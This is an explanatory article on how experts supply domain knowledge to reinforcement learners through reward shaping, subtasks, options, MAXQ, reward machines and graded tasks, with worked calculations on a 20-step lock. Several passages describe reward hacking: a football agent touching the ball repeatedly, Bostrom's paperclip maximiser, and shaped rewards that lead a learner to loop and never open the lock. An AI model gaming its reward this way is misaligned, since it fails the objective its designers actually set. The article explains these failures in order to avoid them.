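# Task decomposition and reward shaping: how human experts give domain knowledge to reinforcement learners, and when it helps or fails

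## Why a reinforcement learner may need an expert's help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go, to control robots and, more recently, to improve the reasoning of language models. A program can learn many tasks from the reward alone, without worked examples. On harder tasks, it may act for a very long time without receiving any reward, and until it receives one it has nothing to learn from.

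An expert who understands the task can help by adding rewards for partial progress (reward shaping), splitting the task into subtasks that the program learns one at a time (task decomposition), or setting a series of easier versions before the real one. With this help, the program can quickly find a solution it otherwise had little hope of finding. But the help can also slow learning or train the program to do something nobody wanted, and much research has tried to work out which will happen.

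### The basic terms

The learner, or agent, is the program that acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes the learner's interaction with its environment as a loop. At each moment the learner is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints. It picks an action by following its policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and the learner receives a reward, which may be zero. One run from a starting state to an end point is an episode.

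The quantity to maximise is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets the scaling and lies between 0 and 1. If the rewards are $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on, the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy illustrates the effect of γ with a row of three cells and a reward of 1 just beyond one end. With γ at 0, only the move that earns the reward immediately has any value. With γ at 1, a step the wrong way from the middle cell is worth as much as a step the right way, since the learner can still turn back and collect the full reward. With γ at 0.9, the shorter route is worth more, which is usually what the designer wants.

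The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, the value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus γ times the value of the next state (or the average value of the possible next states, if the outcome is random). Many learning methods use this relation to turn an estimate for one state into estimates for the states that lead to it.

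Researchers measure the speed of learning in two main ways. Sample complexity is the amount of experience, usually counted in actions or episodes, that a learner needs to reach a policy of a stated quality. Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Someone who trains a robot in a simulator, where mistakes waste only computing time, mostly cares about sample complexity. Regret is the better measure for a system that learns while in use.

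### Sparse rewards

A reward is sparse when almost every state and action earns nothing, typically because the learner is rewarded only for completing the task. Experts often choose sparse rewards because a condition such as "the game is won" is hard to get wrong. But sparse rewards make learning difficult in two ways. The learner has to find the reward before it can learn from it, and it usually explores by mixing in some random actions, which seldom produce a long correct sequence. When it does receive a reward, it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions helped earn it.

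Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, faced this credit problem in 1985 with a simulated cart that had to keep a pole upright. The only feedback came when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. Such a failure usually followed a long series of decisions, any of which might have caused it.

### A lock with twenty steps

An artificial example shows how long random search can take. A lock has 20 steps, and at each step the learner chooses between two actions. The right action moves it forward one step, and the wrong one returns it to the start. The learner earns a reward only for taking 20 right actions in a row, which opens the lock, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A learner that chooses at random needs about 2.1 million actions, on average, to open the lock for the first time.

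Let $E_n$ be the average number of actions needed to get through $n$ steps. The learner must first get through $n-1$ steps, which takes $E_{n-1}$ actions on average, and then take one more. Half the time that action is right and the job is finished. The other half of the time the learner is back at the start and needs another $E_n$. So

$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2.$$

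Since $E_0 = 0$, the first values are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and the general formula is $2^{n+1} - 2$. (If the formula holds for $n-1$, then $E_n = 2(2^n - 2) + 2 = 2^{n+1} - 2$.) For 20 steps, $E_{20}$ is $2^{21} - 2$, or 2,097,150 actions.

The same sum gives the average wait for twenty heads in a row from a fair coin. ThatsMaths' *Twenty Heads in Succession* (2016) uses the same kind of recursion. *A059943*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists matching waits for runs of one to six heads.

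Each attempt from the start has a 1 in $2^{20}$ chance of success, so the learner needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. The average attempt lasts just under two actions, so about half of the learner's experience is of the first step, and it reaches the twentieth step only twice on average. Someone who knew the combination would have opened the lock once every 20 actions, so by its first success the learner's regret, ignoring discounting, is roughly 105,000 openings.

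The learner still has more to learn after its first success. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. In its simplest form, it passes value back only one state at a time. If all estimates start at zero, the first opening gives it a useful estimate for the last step only. It must reach the twentieth step again by luck before it can attach any value to the nineteenth, and so on back to the start. Including the wait for the first opening, the learner needs about 4.2 million actions before it can open the lock dependably. Methods that credit the whole successful path at once avoid the later waits, which make up about half of that total, but they must still find the first opening by luck.

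The figure of 2,097,150, however, is a baseline for blind search. A program that recorded every action that had sent it back, and never repeated one, would open the lock within 230 actions. At worst it would fail once at each step, taking 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 actions, and then need 20 more for a clean run. An ordinary learner does not avoid failed actions in this way when every failure earns zero, because a return to the start looks no worse than anything else. Earlier work had concluded that reinforcement learning without prior information takes exponential time to find a goal, even where every action has a certain outcome. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the problem becomes tractable if each action carries a penalty, or if the learner starts with different initial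 values. The penalty makes actions already tried look worse than untried ones, so the learner tries the untried ones next. Adding the penalty is itself a small piece of expert help, and it takes little effort.

How the state is described also matters. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained two small neural networks on a ten-step lock with a penalty of 1 for each action short of the goal. The network given its current position learned the right actions within 30,000 steps. The network given the list of all its previous actions still failed to reach the goal after 800,000. Choosing actions at random opens a ten-step lock after 2,046 actions on average, so both networks had far more time than they needed to open it by chance. The first network had only ten distinct inputs to learn about, while the second had an enormous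 number of possible histories.

Researchers have long used locks like this one to test exploration, varying the consequence of a mistake. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong action ends the episode, and a learner that does not adapt its exploration as it goes has regret that grows exponentially with the number of steps. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a harder version with two locks, in which each right step carries a small penalty and a dead end carries none. PPO, a widely used algorithm, solved this version at length two but failed at every greater length, because the small penalties drove it into the dead ends. It succeeded about half the time when given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. *ReversedQ* (2026) still uses a lock of this kind as a hard case.

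Many tasks are easier than the lock. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) reports that a simple procedure solves many test environments. It estimates how well each action turns out if the learner acts at random from then on, picks the best, and looks a few steps further ahead if necessary. The work required grows exponentially only with the number of steps it looks ahead, which is typically much smaller than the length of the task. This procedure fails on the lock because random play from the early steps almost never reaches the reward, so the estimates come out at zero. The case for an expert's help is therefore strongest in tasks that resemble the lock.

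### The reward as written

An expert can remedy a sparse reward by writing a fuller one, but the learner optimises the reward as written and has no other access to the true objective, the measure of success that the expert cares about. When the reward differs from the true objective, the learner can earn high reward while failing the objective, which is called reward hacking. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A more extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an agent rewarded only for making paper clips, whose best policy is to turn the whole world into a paper clip factory.

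It is easy to spoil the 20-step lock in the same way. Suppose the expert adds a reward of 0.2 for getting the first step right, as encouragement. One right action followed by one wrong one now collects 0.2 and leaves the learner back at the start, ready to do it again, which comes to 0.1 per action. Opening the lock earns 1.2 over twenty actions, or 0.06 per action. In the long run the best policy under this reward never opens the lock. Any bonus above one ninth has the same effect. (Some forms of added reward provably leave the best policies unchanged; this one does not.)

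Selfridge and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem with their cart. They added a penalty for holding the pole within one degree of vertical, to see whether the learner could balance it some other way. The pole's share of time in that range fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced it further, but the cart failed more often, because the balance of penalties the experimenters had set now made running into the end of the track relatively more attractive.

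### From animal training to machine learning

The practice of rewarding partial progress comes from psychology. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces it to 1943, when the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. A trainer who withheld food until a pigeon bowled unprompted would have waited a very long time. A reinforcement learner faces the same problem when rewards are sparse.

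Skinner first used the word "shaping" in print in 1951, in the article "How to Teach Animals". *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* gives its standard definition as the "differential reinforcement of successive approximations" to a target response. The trainer rewards whatever behaviour comes closest to the target, then requires something closer, so shaping needs some behaviour to start from. To teach a dog to hold its head high, Skinner advised picking a horizontal line on the wall, rewarding the dog whenever its head rises above it, and choosing a higher line once that happens often. A magazine writer challenged him to prove it, and within twenty minutes Skinner had a Dalmatian running up a wall. Peterson notes that luck played a part, as Dalmatians are keen jumpers.

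Skinner's trainer rewards behaviour that falls short of the target and keeps raising the standard. Machine-learning researchers took up both ideas, often separately, and used the word "shaping" for either. The cart experiments of 1985 raised the standard without adding any reward. Learning to balance the pole on a two-metre track took more than 250 failures on average. When the learner trained first on a track of 4.8 metres, then 4, then 3 and finally 2, the whole sequence took 82. In the 1990s, researchers began to acknowledge the debt to psychology explicitly. In *Robot shaping* (1998), Colombetti and Marco Dorigo took the term from the incremental training of animals. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) credited behavioural psychology with ideas for problems like theirs, where a learner must balance a bicycle and also ride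 it to a goal.

By 2005 "shaping" referred to so many methods that Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, distinguished the two senses that mattered to them. In the first, a single task gradually becomes more complex, so that the learner can carry its policy from the easy versions to the full one. In the second, the task stays the same and intermediate rewards are added. On the lock, the first might mean practising on a five-step lock and then a ten-step one, and the second might mean a small reward at every fifth step of the full lock. It is clearer to keep "reward shaping" for added rewards and to call the other method graded tasks, or a curriculum, but papers do not always do so, and some work combines the two. The distinction matters because a theorem about added rewards does not carry over to graded tasks.

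### Kinds of evidence

Proofs give the firmest answers about expert help, because a theorem holds for every task that meets its assumptions. A theorem can show exactly which added rewards are safe or how much a good set of subtasks reduces the learning required. The assumptions are the weak point, and *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* acknowledges at the outset that the theory does not quite predict when learners built on large neural networks succeed or fail.

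Simulation experiments can run the same learner with and without the expert's help and measure the difference. But Murphy warns that results in this field vary so much from run to run that valid conclusions are hard to draw. Also, the researcher, who knows both the task and the algorithm well, often writes the added rewards. Studies of the experts themselves correct for this by asking people for a reward or a list of subtasks, then recording what they write and how often they get it wrong. However, a task that fits into a study session may be simpler than the ones that matter.

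Reports from working robots, vehicles and games show that a method can succeed at full scale. But they seldom include a matching run without the expert's contribution, so it is hard to tell how much that contribution helped. Failed projects are also less likely to be reported. Language-model training offers recent, large-scale evidence, but from an unusual kind of learner. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before it receives any reward, and Yuan and Xie cite a growing body of work in which reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the model could already do. A reward for partial progress may therefore affect such a model differently from a learner that starts with no knowledge, like the one at the lock.

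## What the expert supplies: added rewards, ordered subtasks and graded tasks

Experts usually don't know the lock's whole combination. If they did, they could program it in, and the learner would have nothing left to learn. Even without it, they may be able to tell how far along the learner is, name the main stages, or pick an easier lock for it to practise on. Researchers have developed ways to give the learner each kind of help, and the lock gives a rough idea of how much each one speeds up learning.

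### An added reward for progress

The expert writes a potential function, which scores each state by how promising it is. Each time the learner moves, it earns the change in score as extra reward, with a small correction for discounting. On the lock, a natural score is the number of right steps so far divided by 20. Each right action before the last then earns an extra 0.05, and a wrong action loses all the extra reward gained since the start. The bonus of 0.2 for the first step failed because the learner kept it after a wrong action sent it back to the start. With the potential function, a right first step followed by a wrong one adds up to zero, so the learner gains nothing by repeating them.

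Every action now has a visible result. Suppose the learner repeats any action that earned something and never repeats one that did not. Like the program that recorded its mistakes, it then needs at most 230 actions. On average it guesses wrong at only half the steps, which brings the total down to

$$20 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 125 \text{ actions,}$$

against 2,097,150 for blind search.

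The expert needs to know how to rank the states, but not which action is right at any step. Ranking states is easy for a lock with a counter and harder in almost all other tasks. For example, if a robot must go around a wall to reach a door, a score based on straight-line distance to the door is high on the wrong side of the wall, and the robot may spend a long time there.

### An ordered list of subgoals

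An expert who cannot score every state may still be able to name a few subgoals, which are conditions the learner should meet in order. Each subgoal needs a test for whether the learner has met it. The learner then treats each stretch between subgoals as a subtask with its own policy and reward. Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, use the simplest such reward, 1 at the moment the test becomes true and 0 otherwise.

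Suppose the expert puts checkpoints on the lock at steps 5, 10 and 15, with the open lock as the last subgoal. A wrong action still sends the learner back to the beginning. We assume the learner can replay the parts it has learned without error, and that it learns each part after one success.

The first stage is a five-step lock, which takes 62 actions on average to open. In every later stage the learner must again guess five actions in a row. This takes an average of 32 attempts and 62 guessed actions, but each attempt begins by replaying everything learned so far. A stage with $p$ steps to replay therefore takes $62 + 32p$ actions on average.

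| Steps to learn | Guessing | Replay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 62 | 32 × 0 = 0 | 62 |
| 6–10 | 62 | 32 × 5 = 160 | 222 |
| 11–15 | 62 | 32 × 10 = 320 | 382 |
| 16–20 | 62 | 32 × 15 = 480 | 542 |
| All | 248 | 960 | 1,208 |

So three checkpoints cut the work by a factor of about 1,700. A single checkpoint at step 15 does much less. The first fifteen steps take $2^{16} - 2 = 65{,}534$ actions and the last five take 542, for a total of 66,076. Moving that checkpoint to step 10 brings the total down to 14,332 (2,046 for the first half, then another 2,046 for the second half plus 1,024 replays of the first ten steps). The longest gap accounts for most of the actions, so an expert with only one checkpoint should use it to break up the longest stretch of guesswork.

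The calculation rests on generous assumptions. A learner that passes value back one state at a time needs several successes per part, which doubles the total to about 2,300. Error-free replay is a bigger assumption. Many learners keep choosing one action in ten at random, and on the lock half of those random choices would be wrong. The chance of getting through 15 known steps is then $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%, so more than half of the attempts at the last stage would end before the learner reached anything new. The calculation also assumes that the completion tests never err.

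Some experts know the subtasks but not their order. Han and colleagues ask only for a set of labels, such as "has picked up coffee", and a detector for each. One policy learns to complete each subtask, and a higher-level policy uses the real reward to learn which subtask to attempt next, given those already completed. Han and colleagues argue that people often cannot say how the subtasks combine to produce the reward, and that a wrong or incomplete description can keep the learner from the best policy.

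### Options: a subtask as one long action

Subtasks can also contain smaller subtasks, as a computer program contains subroutines. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes three ways for a programmer to define a subtask: write its full policy, write part of the policy, or specify only when the subtask ends and how good each possible ending is.

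For an option in its simplest form, the expert supplies the full policy. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by the states where it can start, a policy, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each state. Their example "open the door" can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. Limiting where an option can start saves the expert work, because the policy doesn't have to cover every state. A hand-written policy for docking a robot with its battery charger, for instance, only has to cover positions from which the charger is in sight.

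The learner chooses an option as it chooses an action, then follows the option's policy until the option ends. On the lock, an option for steps 6 to 10 would start at step 5, take the five right actions, and end at step 10 or on a return to the beginning. Suppose the learner has four such options and, at each checkpoint, picks at random among the option and the two ordinary actions. It will choose all four options in a row once in 81 attempts on average, compared with about once in a million attempts for choosing twenty right actions in a row without options.

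But the expert has to know the combination to write those four policies. Sutton and colleagues also describe a version in which the expert only gives a value to each state where the option might end. In a four-room building, they gave the target hallway a value of 1 and every other state outside the room a value of 0, and the learner worked out the policy itself.

An extra option can also distract the learner. In *A Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning*, Fasel, Quinlan and Stone taught a program to stack three blocks and gave it a ready-made skill that worked only when all the blocks were on the table. The program learned faster, but it sometimes took apart a half-built stack to use the skill.

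### Partial programs

Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, let the expert write a program with gaps. Each point in the program takes an action, calls another program, returns to the program that called it, or leaves a choice to the learner. In their maze, a program for moving down a hallway runs until it meets an obstacle. The learner then chooses between following the wall, which fails on obstacles that curve inwards, and backing away first, which always works but can waste time. The learner keeps value estimates only for these choice points, and credits each choice with all the reward that arrives before the next choice.

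A partial program can express knowledge that is hard to put as a score or a subgoal. Suppose the expert knows only that the combination uses each action twice in succession. The program lets the learner choose an action, repeats that action if it worked, and then offers another choice. This leaves ten choices instead of twenty. Let $F_n$ be the average number of actions needed to get through $n$ pairs. Then

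$$F_n = F_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}F_n, \quad \text{which gives} \quad F_n = 3(2^n - 1).$$

After $n-1$ pairs, the learner takes one more action. Half the time the action is right and the program repeats it; otherwise the learner starts again. Completing ten pairs takes 3,069 actions on average.

The program rules out everything it does not mention. If the expert is wrong about even one pair, the learner cannot try the right combination and will never open the lock. A bad score for progress can slow a learner greatly, but it does not rule out any policy.

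### MAXQ: subtasks that ignore what does not matter

In Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, the expert defines the subtasks but writes no policies. For each subtask, the expert supplies a test for when it is over, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a reward for each way it might end.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It must fetch a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. Dietterich splits the task into two subtasks, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate, to drive to a given place.

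MAXQ splits the value of choosing subtask $a$ within a larger task $i$ into two parts:

$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

Here $V$ is the reward the learner expects while carrying out $a$ from state $s$, and $C$ is the reward it expects for finishing $i$ afterwards. Suppose the passenger is three squares away and the destination is four squares beyond that. Get takes three moves and a pickup, so $V$ is −4. Put takes four moves and a drop-off that earns 20, so $C$ is 15. Ignoring discounting, choosing Get is worth 11.

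This split lets each subtask ignore parts of the state. The passenger's destination is irrelevant while the taxi is on its way to fetch them, and Navigate can ignore whether anyone is in the taxi. An ordinary learner needs 3,000 estimates for this task, one for each of six actions in 500 states. MAXQ needs 632 when the irrelevant variables are removed. According to *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, it needs 14,000 if they stay in, so the saving comes from removing them, and the hierarchy alone increases the number of estimates.

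The taxi also learns navigation once and uses it for both Get and Put. Reuse would also help with the lock if its combination were one five-step pattern repeated four times. A learner given this structure would need 62 actions to find the pattern and 15 to repeat it three more times, or 77 in all.

One mistake an expert can make is to define a subtask's goal too loosely. In Parr's maze, a subtask called ExitHall is meant to take the learner down a hallway to the next intersection. If the subtask counts as finished at any intersection, the learner will step back into the one it has just left, because that takes fewer steps. Dietterich had to specify that the intersection be a different one.

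The expert can also easily leave out a variable that matters. Suppose the taxi has a fuel tank and receives a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. The penalty arrives while the taxi is driving, so a Navigate subtask whose state omits the fuel level cannot predict it consistently, even though fuel seems irrelevant to steering. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to assign the penalty to the top-level task, which controls when the taxi refuels.

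A third problem comes from judging a subtask separately from the rest of the task. If a room has two doors and leaving by either counts equally, the learner takes the nearer one even when the goal is by the other. The advantage of Dietterich's approach is that the learner can reuse the same policy wherever the goal is.

### Reward machines

A list fixes one order for the subtasks, which may be stricter than the task requires. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) writes the order as a small diagram of machine states, each representing a stage of the task, joined by arrows. Each arrow has an event and a reward. When the event occurs, the machine moves along the arrow and the learner receives the reward. The expert also supplies a labelling function, which detects which events have just occurred.

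Their simplest machine describes the task of bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. It begins in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to "has coffee" when the learner reaches a coffee machine. Reaching the office in the "has coffee" state earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The learner bases its choices on the machine state as well as its own position, because reaching the office earns a reward only if it has coffee.

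If the task also includes delivering mail to the office, the diagram branches, and the learner can collect the coffee and the mail in either order, depending on which is closer. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to learn more from each experience, by replaying it as if it had happened in every machine state. A learner that reaches the office without coffee can then use the same route later, when it has the coffee.

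The expert has to draw the diagram carefully. On the lock, the obvious machine has one arrow each for reaching steps 5, 10 and 15, and a last one for opening the lock. Suppose the learner has a separate policy for each machine state, and the expert forgets that a wrong action sends the learner back to the beginning. If the learner reaches step 5 and then makes a mistake, it returns to the beginning while the machine stays in its second state. The policy for that state was never trained on the first five steps, so the learner has to guess them again. The four stages now take 62, 1,984, 63,488 and 2,031,616 actions, a total of 2,097,150, which is the same as for blind search. Adding arrows that return the machine to its first state after a mistake brings the total back to 1,208.

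### Graded tasks

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) points out that graded tasks depend on methods for transferring knowledge from one version of the task to the next. In the simplest case, the learner keeps its policy or value estimates. The expert can make a task easier by simplifying the goal, starting the learner closer to it, or changing how the environment responds.

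On the lock, simplifying the goal means practising on the first five steps, then the first ten, and so on. Under the same assumptions, this takes 1,208 actions, the same number as with the checkpoints.

The learner needs fewer actions if it starts closer to the goal. If it starts at step 15 and returns there after each mistake, it opens the lock after 62 actions. It then starts at step 10, where it has to guess five new steps before it reaches a part it knows, then at step 5, and finally at the beginning. The four stages take 248 actions of guessing plus 30 to run through the known endings, or 278 altogether. The learner no longer replays the known part before every guess, which took most of the actions before. However, someone has to be able to put the learner at step 15. A simulator can usually do that, but a real robot may have to walk to its starting point, as Fasel and colleagues note.

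Changing how the environment responds can help just as much. Suppose a wrong action on the practice lock moves the learner back one step instead of all the way. Getting past step $k$ then takes $2k$ actions on average, so blind search reaches the end in an average of 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 actions. The right actions are the same as on the real lock, so what the learner finds out still applies. Practice on a lock with a different combination would be useless or harmful, because the learner would have to unlearn the wrong actions.

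In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) used this approach in simulation, gradually returning the altered physics to normal. *shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats changes to the physics and to the starting states as two forms of the same idea.

It is hard to change a physical machine gradually. In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) trained a one-legged robot to hop at 69% of its full weight, then 84%, then 100%. Its policy had only two adjustable numbers, so they could test the whole range and map which settings earned any reward. The share that did fell from 46% at the lightest weight to 20% at full weight. The best setting at the lightest weight was barely inside the region that earned reward at full weight, so a learner that moved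 straight to full weight before quite finishing the first version could have earned nothing, with no indication of which way to adjust. They used the middle weight to prevent this. Heim and colleagues conclude that each version must leave the learner with settings that can still earn reward in the next.

Even when the policy carries over, practicing on another task first may not reduce the total training needed. In the 1985 cart experiments, Selfridge and colleagues found that a learner trained on a light pole adapted to a heavy one after only 20 more failures. But learning the light pole had taken 68 failures, so the total of 88 was no better than the 86 needed to learn the heavy pole from scratch.

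### What the expert must know

| Format | What the expert must know | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward | How promising each state is compared with the others | Giving a high score to a dead end, or paying for progress and not charging for its loss |
| Ordered subgoals | The stages, their order and a test for completing each | Leaving one gap too long, or insisting on an order the task does not need |
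| Options | Where each subtask can start, when it should stop, and either how to do it or what each ending is worth | Supplying a skill that the learner goes out of its way to use |
| Partial program | Which actions are worth considering in each situation | Ruling out the best policy |
| MAXQ hierarchy | Which subtasks use which, how good each ending is, and which state variables matter in each | Writing a completion test with an easy way out, or dropping a variable that affects the reward |
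| Reward machine | Which events matter, how each changes what to do next, and how to detect them | Leaving out an arrow, often the one for a setback |
| Graded tasks | Which easier version leads to a policy that still works in the next, and when to move on | Choosing practice that does not carry over, or that costs more than it saves |

### Turning one format into another

Experts can convert much of this knowledge from one format to another. The simplest way to turn subgoals into added rewards is to reward the learner each time it completes one. But if the state doesn't show which subgoals the learner has completed, it may be able to collect the same reward repeatedly. Adding the machine state of a reward machine to what the learner observes provides that record. The expert can then score the machine states instead of every state in the world.

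Toro Icarte and colleagues automate this by treating the machine as a small task of its own, computing the value of each machine state, and turning those values into a potential function. In the coffee task, with a discount factor of 0.9, the learner gets an extra 0.09 for each action that leaves it without coffee and 0.10 for each action after it has coffee but before it delivers it. The difference gives it a slight incentive to fetch the coffee. Oddly, stepping on a decoration earns an extra 0.9 or 1.0, because the method must give every state that ends the task the same score.

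They also turn each arrow into an option, with a bonus for triggering that arrow. Parr and Russell point out that options can be written as partial programs. Graded tasks can also produce options. Once a learner has mastered an easy task, Fasel and colleagues' language lets a teacher offer the resulting policy as a single action in a harder one.

MAXQ cannot express some of the knowledge an expert might supply. For example, one of Parr's maze programs takes a step back and then five steps sideways, whatever happens. MAXQ subtasks cannot do this because they end when something in the world changes and cannot count steps. Dietterich had to replace the program with a subgoal of ending up at least one square back and three to the side, and give the subtask its starting position so that it could check whether it had reached the subgoal.

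A conversion can also change how much harm a mistake does. If the machine for the coffee task is converted into options, the policy for fetching coffee heads for the nearest coffee, even when another is on the way to the office. This is because the nearest coffee earns the policy its bonus soonest, and nothing afterwards counts. If the same machine is converted into a potential function, the learner still works towards the full return and can learn to take the better route.

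## What has been proved about added rewards

An added reward can lead to the wrong behavior even when it is given only for real progress. Suppose the expert gives 0.1 for every right step on the 20-step lock, keeps the reward of 1 for opening it, and allows 200 actions per episode, with no discounting. Opening the lock at once earns 20 × 0.1 + 1 = 3.0. But the learner can take 19 right steps and then a deliberate wrong one, which earns 1.9 and returns it to the start. If it does this nine times and opens the lock with its last 20 actions, it earns 9 × 1.9 + 3.0 = 20.1, the most that 200 actions can earn. A learner that sees only its position cannot tell how many times it has repeated the loop, so its best policy is to repeat it ten times, for 19.0, and never open the lock.

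In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and its reward had the same fault. In both cases the learner keeps the reward for making progress even after it undoes that progress.

### Why loops stop paying

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an added reward based on a potential function does not have this fault. If $\Phi(s)$ is the score of state $s$, a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

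$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the score on the lock is 0.1 for each right step so far and there is no discounting, a right step from the start still earns 0.1. But the wrong action at step 19 now loses 1.9, so a full lap from the start to step 19 and back earns nothing overall.

The same holds for any loop. Over $T$ actions, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

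The score of each state along the way is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last scores remain. In a loop the first and last states are the same, so without discounting the sum is zero.

With discounting, individual steps of a loop can still earn added reward. In the coffee task, the potential function gave 0.09 for every action that left the learner without coffee. At a discount factor of 0.9, wandering about for ever earns a discounted total of 0.9 in added reward. Fetching and delivering the coffee also earns 0.9, as does stepping on a decoration straight away. Because the total is the same whatever the learner does, the added reward doesn't favour any policy.

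### Why the best policies stay the same

The telescoping sum also proves the general result. Assume that γ is below 1, that the scores have some upper and lower limit, and that the task has no end. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, and the total added reward approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$. So for every policy π, the value with the added reward is

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s).$$

Every policy loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change. This property, called policy invariance, means that the best policies remain the best.

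Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives a second proof that works with the values of single actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the expected reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

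$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the same equation for the task with the added reward, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. So the optimal action values of the new task are the old ones minus $\Phi(s)$. Because every action in a state shifts by the same amount, the best action does not change.

Klassen also points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. If a policy falls 0.1 short of the best return with the added reward, it also falls 0.1 short without it. This matters because learners often don't reach the exact optimum.

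When γ is 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state and that this state has a score of zero. The lock doesn't meet the first condition unless the episode has a time limit, because a learner could go round for ever.

### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of reward added to moves between states can lead to a worse policy, unless the expert knows more about the task. Without discounting, this is because an added reward that is not a difference in scores must give different totals along two routes between the same two states. A task can then be designed in which the route with less added reward is slightly better by the true objective, and the learner will take the other one.

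Other bonuses can still be harmless in some tasks. On the 20-step lock, a bonus for the first step alone is harmless if it is below one ninth, so 0.1 would be safe. On a 23-step lock, the same bonus makes looping worth 0.05 per action and opening the lock only 0.048, so the best policy is to loop. An expert therefore needs to know the length of the lock to use this bonus safely.

Later work has found other safe forms of added reward for tasks with more structure. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several. One, by Forbes and colleagues, requires a task that consists of episodes. It allows bonuses that are not differences in scores, as long as later deductions cancel all of them by the end of the episode.

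### The potential function as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; a note first published in 2003) showed that a potential function has the same effect as a set of starting estimates. A Q-learner that receives the added reward and starts with all its estimates at zero is equivalent to one that receives no added reward but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state $s$.

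Q-learning adjusts an estimate in proportion to its error, the difference between what the last move suggests the action is worth and the current estimate. For the first learner the error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The second learner's estimates are $Q + \Phi$, so its error is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big),$$

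which is the same expression. Given the same experience, both learners make the same adjustments, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). Most learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, where a constant difference has no effect, so the two also behave identically.

For a learner that stores its estimates in a table, Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the initial estimates instead of adding a reward. An added reward may still be useful when the states are continuous and there is no table to fill in.

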